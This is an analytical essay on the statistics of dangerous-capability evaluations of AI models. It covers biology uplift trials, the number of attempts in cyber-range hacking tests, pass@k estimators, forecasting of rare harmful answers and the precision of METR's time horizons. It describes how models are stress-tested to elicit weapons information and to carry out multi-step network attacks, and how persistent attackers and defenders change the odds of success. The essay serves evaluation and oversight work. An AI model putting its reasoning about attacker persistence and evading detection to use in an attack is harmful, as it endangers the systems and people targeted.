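Written plans may not reveal whether people can do the physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked on five tasks, and the preregistered primary outcome was completion of a core sequence of three.

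Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a large drop in success, no effect, or a rise from 6.6% to about 17%.

The researchers based the size of the trial on expected success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, for which about 75 people per group would give 90% power. Superforecasters and subject experts, surveyed separately, also expected much higher rates than the trial found. At the internet group's observed success rate, the researchers calculated that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. They had chosen those effects independently of the observed difference, so the calculation does more than restate the null result. A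 trial that looks large enough when planned can therefore have too little power because the task proves too hard, and a court should not treat that as the same fault as planning a trial with only ten people.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after the results were known. They estimated that the AI models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. The analysis gave an 85.5% probability that the AI models helped.

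At 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, the share of participants who reached the stage was also higher in the AI group than in the internet group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task was statistically significant (p = 0.025). But this was one of several secondary comparisons, so the argument over OpenAI's correction applies here too.

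Whether the trial is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be too much. Both intervals end at 2.62, so neither excludes a doubling, but both exclude Anthropic's 2025 mark of 2.8 times. A developer could cite that as reassurance, because a trial with too little power to detect a moderate effect can still rule out a large one. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic's mark applied to scores on written plans and this ratio applies to completed laboratory work. Hong and colleagues also warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. Participants got four hours of training in using AI, 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used.

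### System cards in late 2026

The most recent system cards report less from controlled trials with people than the 2025 card did. In April 2026, Anthropic still included two uplift trials in its card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of that part of the card, participants in the virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, and differences between the groups of participants may explain this as much as differences between the models.

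In September 2026, Anthropic's human-run results for Claude Mythos 5.1 came from expert ratings and a planning exercise. Anthropic reported no control group or confidence intervals for these results. The exercise paired five biologists with specialists in using AI models and gave them 16 hours to work on a defensive problem in agriculture. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Treating the nine as a sample of similar people gives a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 97% for that share. Each answer is also a guess about how a control group would have done, which is a more serious problem than the wide interval.

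Three chemistry experts also rated the help they received from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and one gave it a 0. None gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. If the three were a random sample of similar experts, the formula for zero successes rules out only that more than 63% of such experts would give a 4.

These ratings mattered because Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce known kinds of weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new kinds. Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, citing the model's weaknesses, such as poor strategic judgment and few new ideas. *Review of the CB risk determination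 in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that most of this determination rests on evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts.

Anthropic's use of only a few experts is partly defensible because it was not estimating a success rate. If they work closely with a model and keep finding the same kind of error, they can establish that the weakness exists, but not how often it would stop a capable team.

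The groups were somewhat larger for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. According to the model's system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another considered the task impossible in 16 hours without the model. The corresponding 95% intervals are 54% to 96% and 62% to 98%. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not reach CB-2, but asks what higher number would have meant that it did. Without that threshold, nobody can calculate how many participants the exercise needed.

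### Why the trials stay small

These trials are small partly because they are expensive. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours of paid time in total, on top of the cost of staff and a secure laboratory. Recruits also had to be available for the whole period and have almost no relevant experience. Even trials done on a computer can be small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had one group of 10 participants, who worked over two months, and another of 47.

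Time is a harder constraint. The laboratory work alone took almost twice the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice gives as a usual minimum for evaluations, and the results came out six months later. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models while the trial was running. Mythos 5.2 came out about two months after Mythos 5.1, so a developer that waited for such a trial before each release would have to release models much less often.

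Some trials are risky to run because each repetition exposes more people to information about biological threats. OpenAI deliberately limited the number of participants in its trial for this reason. It also screened them for criminal records, had them sign confidentiality agreements and took away the experts' phones. The risk of exposure is the best reason a developer can give for a small trial, but it is a weaker reason when researchers can use harmless substitute tasks, as Hong and colleagues did.

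Developers could share the burden of running large trials. Hong and colleagues tested three companies' models together, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the charitable funder Sentinel Bio. Their trial had more than 75 people per group, which makes it harder for a developer to argue that ten per group is the state of the art under European law. The developer could reply that even this trial was too small, given the participants' success rates.

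*Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven developers, credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. A legal rule that penalized developers for small trials but not for missing ones would give them a reason to run none.

### Treating an inconclusive result as a crossing

A developer can avoid most of this dispute by treating the model as if it had reached the threshold, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. If the developer admits that its trial could not rule out the capability and applies the safeguards the capability would require, it has made no unsupported claim, and a larger trial could not have led to stronger protection at that threshold.

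This answer holds only if the developer applies all the safeguards that its policy requires at the threshold, and those safeguards work. The developer must also apply them to every model whose results are inconclusive, so the precaution for Opus 4 does not defend the determination about Sonnet 4.

Precaution has drawbacks that a larger trial might have avoided. Biologists with legitimate work may lose access to a model that was never dangerous. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a compromise for Mythos 5.2 in which everyone can use Fable, the version with strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organizations can apply for Mythos. The developer also has less reason to keep measuring. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the relevant safeguards are in place, and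 may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

Anthropic has "conservatively treated" its recent models as having reached CB-1, so showing that a trial was too small to rule out CB-1 adds little to a critic's case. The dispute is then about the next threshold, CB-2. The company still says its models have not reached it, but the evidence comes from few people, and Anthropic has not stated what number would count as crossing the threshold. As a precaution, it restricted access to Mythos 5.1's advanced biology capabilities even though it concluded that the model was below CB-2. A critic of that decision would have to show that reaching CB-2 required safeguards beyond those Anthropic had already applied.

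## Hacking tests and the number of attempts

Hacking tests need no human participants, so most of the reasons for keeping biology trials small do not apply. The developer puts a model in a simulated computer system with a goal and some tools, lets it work until it succeeds or reaches a limit, then resets the system and runs the test again. Some tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a program or server to find hidden text. Others use a cyber range, a simulated network where the model must complete a long chain of steps.

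A model can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next, because its output is partly random and an early choice can change everything that follows. If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, a test with one attempt misses the capability 98% of the time, but an attacker who tries 30 times has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^30), and one who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance. A single failed attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks the capability, because it excludes only success rates above 95% at the 95% confidence level.

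### Pass@k and its estimator

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Testers can measure it by making k attempts at each task and recording whether any of them worked, but the result then varies a lot from one test to the next. OpenAI's researchers published the usual remedy when they introduced Codex, an early code-writing model. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made a larger number of attempts, n, at each task, counted the successes, c, and estimated

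pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the n that the testers made, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the share of possible k-attempt tests in which every attempt would have failed. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per task, calculated pass@k for k up to 100, and averaged the results over 164 programming problems.

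With one success in ten attempts and k = 5, the estimate is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. Putting the observed rate of 10% into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 41%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. For a single task, its result is too low on average, so in a dangerous capability test it makes the model look safer than it is.

If all n attempts at a task fail, the estimator gives zero for every k up to n and cannot be calculated for larger k. A reported pass@k of 0% is therefore no evidence about an attacker who makes more attempts than the developer did. The upper bound from the rule for zero successes is more useful. If the attempts are independent, the 95% upper bound on pass@k is 1 − 0.05^(k/n), which depends only on the ratio of the attacker's attempts to the developer's.

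If a developer makes as many attempts as the attacker would and none succeeds, the upper bound on the attacker's chance of success is still 95%, which rules out almost nothing. To lower the bound to 10%, the developer needs about 28 unsuccessful attempts, with no successes, for each attempt the attacker could make, or 2,844 for an attacker with 100.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

These formulas describe one task, but developers usually report an average over many, and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k fails if p is that average. Three of the example problems in Chen and colleagues' paper had success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5% per attempt. The average is about 36%, for which the formula gives a pass@10 of 99%. The pass@10 rates for the individual tasks are almost 100%, 84% and 5%, which average 63%. Extra attempts add little on the easy task, which the model would usually solve anyway, or on the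 hardest one.

The error can be very large. GPT-J, an older model that Chen and colleagues also tested, solved 11.6% of the problems with one attempt and 27.7% with 100. The formula would have predicted more than 99.9% with 100 attempts. A critic who extrapolates from a developer's average success rate to a persistent attacker will therefore overstate the danger, often badly, and needs the counts for each task instead.

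Developers can make the opposite mistake when a model fails every attempt. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of 20 tasks and all 100 fail. The developer can exclude an average success rate above 3%, but not a 45% success rate on a single task, because the model attempted each task only five times. If solving even one of the tasks would count as crossing the threshold, the relevant figure is 45%.

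### Attempt counts in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, developers differed widely in what they disclosed about their tests. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI reported pass@12 for GPT-5 on capture-the-flag and cyber range tests, Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cyber tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic reported flexible computing limits for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI or three Chinese developers. If a model fails all 12 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate per attempt is 22%. With 50 failed attempts, the bound is 5.8%.

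The most detailed public counts come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It was the first model to complete the attack. Weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the same token limit.

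On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts and that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical failure stopped its last one.

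| Model | Cyber range | Attempts | Successes | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 10 | 6 | 26% to 88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 | 11 | 72% to 100% |
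| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 | 12 | 74% to 100% |

These samples show that the models have the capability, since a single success is enough for that, but they are too small to measure it precisely. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones alone could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37 in Fisher's exact test).

The hacking tests also have too few attempts to show that a weaker model lacks the capability. Claude Opus 4.6 had 10 attempts at The Last Ones in April and never finished it, which leaves an upper bound of 26% on its success rate. Opus 4.5 had only five attempts at the full 100 million tokens. A model that succeeds 30% of the time, as Mythos Preview did, would fail all five 17% of the time. The number of steps completed is better evidence of a real gap. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of 32 steps, and Mythos Preview averaged 22.

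In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI wrote that this did not necessarily show the model was weak at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office part of the network. The newer version then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. This does not prove that the April result was a false negative, since the model had changed, but a developer who had taken the April failure as a lack of capability could have relied on that conclusion only briefly.

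A developer accused of running too few attempts could argue that small numbers are the state of the art. AISI normally makes five attempts at each of its harder capture-the-flag tasks. Even the EU's AI Office has taken part in a joint exercise with AISI and Australia that used 10 attempts per task, as *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes. A critic could answer that these bodies were measuring what models can do and improving their methods, not certifying that a model was below a threshold, which usually takes more attempts.

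A sound test does not need the same number of attempts at every task. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch proposes continuing on tasks where the results are still uncertain and stopping where the estimate is precise enough. A developer who adopted such a rule before testing could defend making few attempts at some tasks more easily than one who made five attempts at every task.

### The limit on each attempt

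The developer also decides how long each attempt may last. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Suppose a developer has a budget of one billion tokens for that range. It could run 10 attempts of 100 million tokens or 100 attempts of 10 million. If every attempt fails, the second plan gives a tighter upper bound on the success rate, 3% instead of 26%. But Mythos Preview would have failed all 100 of the shorter attempts, while it succeeded in three of the 10 longer ones. The 3% bound would have been correct for attempts of 10 million tokens, but it would not have applied to an attacker who can pay for longer ones.

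Shorter tasks have the same problem to a lesser degree. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the testing company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A time limit can have the same effect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an academic test, reports pass@3 with a two-hour limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), so all 12 of its successes would have counted as failures under a two-hour limit.

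Raising the limit does not solve the problem, because testers have not found where the gains end. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on AISI's first two ranges and observed no plateau in performance as computing budgets rose. An upper bound from a hacking test therefore holds only for the budget the developer allowed. For this reason, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. If the success rate is still rising at the highest budget, the score understates what the model can do.

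Cost is a weak excuse for small samples in these tests. AISI's attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Its capture-the-flag suite had 71 tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' study, so at that average, 29 attempts at each would cost about $21,000. The cyber ranges are more expensive, but even on Zero Energy the fastest run used about $50 of computing. AISI admits that its samples in the joint study were "too few to precisely estimate true success rates", but it is a public body with less money for this than the companies whose models it tests.

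### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

In a 2025 Anthropic paper, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict rare harms from tests in which the harmful behavior did not appear.

The method starts from the observation that some failed queries are more reassuring than others. One wording of a dangerous request might produce a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and another once in a billion, though both usually fail. Jones and colleagues call this chance the elicitation probability. They could calculate it for a specific harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the answer to appear.

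They then extrapolated from the most dangerous queries in the sample:

1. Calculate the elicitation probability p for each test query and convert it into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest scores. In a sample of 1,000, these are the top 1%.
3. Plot the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high against the score, and fit a straight line through the ten points.
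4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in 100,000 to predict the most dangerous query among 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the far end of the curve takes this form.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts for the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also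 underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

These forecasts are good enough to warn a developer that a rare failure is likely at scale, but they are a poor basis for certifying that a model is just below a threshold unless the developer leaves a margin much wider than a factor of ten. They also assume that later queries resemble the test queries, while a real attacker changes their queries in response to refusals.

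The method would be difficult to apply to hacking. Jones and colleagues studied answers to single questions, where calculating the probability of a given answer takes little compute. A hacking attempt can run to millions of tokens and succeed by many routes, so testers would have to estimate its success rate by repeating it, and if every attempt failed they would have no rates to fit a line through. Still, the paper weakens the defense that a small sample cannot support any claim about rare misuse, since the developer's testers could have recorded how close the model came to giving a harmful answer.

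### Google DeepMind's milestones

In 2024 Google DeepMind had tried another way to estimate a model's chance of success when successes are rare. Phuong and colleagues split a long task into milestones and ran the model ten times on each, starting from a prepared position. If a model has to pass four milestones in order, its chance of finishing is the product of its chances of passing each one, so modest upper bounds on those chances can multiply to a very low upper bound for the whole task.

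On one task, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at all four milestones. From each model's 40 failures, Phuong and colleagues calculated a 97.5% upper bound below 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one trial. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have given an upper bound of 8.8%. Nearly all of the difference comes from assuming that the milestones are the only route to success.

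That assumption often fails. A model may reach the goal in a different order, skip a milestone or find a route the testers did not think of. Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that milestone estimates can understate how often a model completes the whole task. In an experiment on ten tasks where any correct final answer counted as a success, the true rate lay outside the method's 97.5% interval on seven.

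For milestones that the model never passed, DeepMind also tried expert guidance. At each step the model proposed several actions, ordered by how likely it was to take them, and an expert picked the first that would make progress. The further down the list the expert had to go, the lower the estimated chance of success without help. The scoring rule halved the estimate at each step even when the expert accepted the model's first choice. Adding ten trivial steps to a task would therefore cut the estimate by a factor of 1,024 without making the task noticeably harder, so the estimate cannot be treated as a probability.

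*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses those 40 failures to estimate the largest number of attempts for which an attacker's chance of finishing stays below 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. The test results support that limit for up to 185 attempts if the attacker must start over after every failure, but for only 10 if the attacker keeps the progress already made.

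Both figures assume that a model does at least as well from the prepared positions as it would from positions it reached by itself, which the test did not check. But the gap between the figures matters in practice, because an intruder who fails at one step may still have access to the parts of the network already taken. A developer who assumes that a failure ends this access will overstate what a clean record proves.

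### Choosing k

A high k suits hacking better than most dangerous tasks because each attempt takes little effort and success is usually obvious. An intruder, whether a person or a model, can see whether a stolen password works. AISI finds that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work. The average success rate can also understate what a persistent attacker would achieve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 59% of attempts at 10 long attack scenarios, but solved 9 of them at least once.

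The joint study with AISI describes a measure proposed by Irregular, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 per attempt, a model that succeeds 2% of the time costs $500 per success. The measure also gives a way to choose k without guessing how long an attacker would keep trying, because the number of attempts available is the attacker's budget divided by the cost of an attempt.

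When all n attempts at a task fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, by the rule of three. The average cost per success could therefore be as low as a third of the developer's total spending on the task. If a developer spent $300 on 30 failed attempts, a success could still cost as little as about $100 on average, and few people would call an attack out of reach at that price.

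Developers can answer that a real attacker cannot retry indefinitely without consequences. AISI notes that its ranges in April had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts. Zero Energy had stronger controls, but Thesis9 reports that no security team was watching there either, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

Detection can greatly reduce the chance that repeated attempts succeed. Suppose a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of success before detection is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10), or about 17%, compared with 87% over 100 attempts without detection. If half of all failures alert the defender, the chance of success falls to 4%.

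Detection is a good reason for a low k when the feared harm is an attack on one particular well-guarded system, but a poor one when the attacker could target any of a thousand ordinary businesses, because catching an intruder at one company does not protect the next. In the same example, an attacker willing to try ten similar companies would have an 84% chance of getting into at least one.

Pass@k is also based on the assumption that someone can tell which attempt worked. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of Chen and colleagues' problems with one attempt, and 77.5% with 100 attempts and a test to pick out a correct answer. When the researchers instead picked the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, it solved only 44.5%, so most of the benefit of repetition was lost. A novice with 100 plans for a biological weapon would also lack a quick test, because checking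 each plan would take laboratory work. Applying the k of a hacking test to such a task would therefore overstate the danger.

A critic also has to choose a reasonable k. At $10 per attempt, an attacker with $1 million could make 100,000 attempts. Bringing the upper bound on that attacker's chance of success down to 10% would take about 2.8 million attempts at every task without a single success, which no developer could run. A critic has a stronger case if k comes from the developer's own account of the risk. If a company's risk scenario describes a criminal group working for months, and the EU's Code of Practice requires the company to match that group's elicitation abilities, one attempt per task is hard to defend. If the scenario is a single attack on a closely monitored network, the developer can reasonably argue for a much smaller number.

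## METR's time-horizon estimates and the shortage of long tasks

A developer who has run too few attempts at a hacking task can usually run more. But some claims can be strengthened only with new tasks, which are harder to get. The best-documented example of this problem is the time horizon, a measure of general capability from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this is not how long a model can work on its own. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

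### How METR fits the estimate

METR's suite, as expanded in January 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. METR estimated how long most tasks take people by paying skilled professionals to try them and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it mainly relied on expert estimates. A model makes six to eight attempts at each task, and each attempt passes or fails.

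METR (2026), in a March post on the method's assumptions, gives a formula equivalent to this one for the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person t hours:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family.

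METR's March figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The curve then predicts an 82% success rate on one-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so METR had few tasks on which this model should fail more often than it succeeds. This makes it hard to tell where the curve crosses 50%.

METR calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Each repetition draws a random sample of task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. If an estimate depends on a handful of tasks, samples without them give very different horizons, so the interval is wide.

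### How the intervals widened

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares estimates from the original suite of 170 tasks with those from the expanded suite. The expansion raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The figures for Opus 4.6, which came out later, are from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026). The "spread" is the upper end of the interval divided by the lower end.

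| Model | Original suite, hours (95% interval) | Spread | Expanded suite, hours (95% interval) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.9 (0.5–1.6) | 3.4 | 1.0 (0.5–1.8) | 3.3 |
| o3 | 1.6 (0.8–2.8) | 3.4 | 2.0 (1.2–3.4) | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 (1.1–4.7) | 4.1 | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 (1.8–21.1) | 11.5 | 5.3 (2.8–12.2) | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 12 (5.3–66) | 12.5 |

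On the original suite, the spread more than tripled between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.5. The added tasks narrowed it for Opus 4.5, but it widened again with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote of the 12-hour estimate, "I don't take the specific number literally." In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the expanded suite as "now nearly saturated".

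On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public page, with the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." That was still the page's last logged update in October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. By then METR had corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and its data file listed Opus 4.5's time horizon as about 4.9 hours, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

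On November 20, METR published a larger revision in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The revision includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

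### METR's own cautions

METR (2026), a January post by one of the method's main authors, says that "time horizon is not precise". For Opus 4.5, the author could not tell whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR built the measure to find how fast AI was improving, and the post says the trend mattered most, "not the exact time horizon of any particular model". A safety threshold needs the horizon of a particular model, which is less reliable than the trend.

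The estimate also applies only to the kind of task in the suite. These tasks are self-contained, with clear goals and automatic scoring, and METR found that models do worse on messier work. When METR applied the method to tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

A few tasks can change an estimate substantially. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the drop came from five research-engineering tasks, on which Opus 4.6 had done much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR considered the scores legitimate.

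The estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved its 50% point to longer tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

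METR's intervals don't account for errors in the human completion times. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, and it calculates that about one in five of its estimated times is wrong by more than a factor of four. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The estimated rate of improvement changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so METR's main finding about the trend holds.

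### Why more attempts do not replace more tasks

Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passes about a third, always fails about a third and has mixed results on the rest. If METR ran a hundred more attempts, it would learn little about the tasks that GPT-5 always passes or always fails, and nothing about tasks outside the suite.

Miller treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible tasks. The average score is uncertain partly because another sample of tasks might have been easier or harder, and partly because the model might have scored differently on the same tasks. For n tasks with K attempts each, the variance of the average score is

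(variance between tasks) / n + (variance within tasks) / (nK).

The standard error is the square root of this sum. Extra attempts reduce only the part that comes from variation within tasks.

Suppose the variance is 0.15 between tasks and 0.10 within tasks. These add up to 0.25, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result when the average success rate is 50%. The values are realistic, since GPT-5's variances would be about 0.17 between tasks and 0.08 within tasks if it succeeded half the time on each task where its results were mixed.

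| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total runs | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 8.7 |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 8.7 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 |

With 20 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about ±17 points after 1,000 runs, and no number of further runs would reduce it noticeably. Spreading the same 1,000 runs over 200 tasks reduces the margin to about ±6 points.

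A developer who treats 1,000 runs on 20 tasks as 1,000 independent results will calculate a standard error of 1.6 points, less than a fifth of the true figure. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers in this way. The total number of runs is therefore a poor measure of a test's size, and a critic should ask how many different tasks it included.

Even the number of tasks can mislead if many are alike. Miller gives the example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where accounting for questions that share a passage triples the standard error. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) wrote six versions of each of 30 questions and counted them as 30 independent items, not 180. Likewise, METR's 228 tasks contain less information than 228 unrelated ones, which is why its bootstrap resamples task families first.

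METR increased its number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. If a model passes about half of these tasks, with GPT-5's variances and six attempts per task, and the tasks are independent, the increase reduces the standard error of its score from 11.4 points to 7.6. Unlimited attempts at the original 14 tasks would have reduced it only to 10.9.

Developers can use the formula to plan a test. For a fixed number of runs, one attempt at each of many tasks is always best, but a new task usually costs far more than another run. The best number of attempts per task is √[(within-task variance / between-task variance) × (cost of a task / cost of a run)]. If a task costs 100 times as much as a run, the variances in the example give about eight attempts. METR's six to eight attempts per task are therefore reasonable, and making 50 would waste money.

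More attempts do help when the claim concerns specific tasks. If a developer's policy defines its threshold as an average score on 20 named tasks, nobody has to generalize to other tasks, so variation between tasks no longer adds to the standard error. After 1,000 runs, that error is only one point. The developer still has to explain why those 20 tasks represent the danger.

### Thresholds expressed as a time horizon

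Suppose a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards when a model's 50% horizon reaches 16 hours. On METR's original suite, the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1.8 to 21.1 hours, so the developer could not have determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. On the expanded suite, which had more than twice as many long tasks, the interval for the same model ended at 12.2 hours, and the developer could have reported that it was below the threshold.

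For Opus 4.6, the interval from 5.3 to 66 hours again leaves the question open, as it would for a threshold of 40 hours. But a test that has become too easy for models can still show that a model is above a lower threshold. The interval for Opus 4.6 lies entirely above four hours, so it supports a finding that the model crossed a four-hour threshold.

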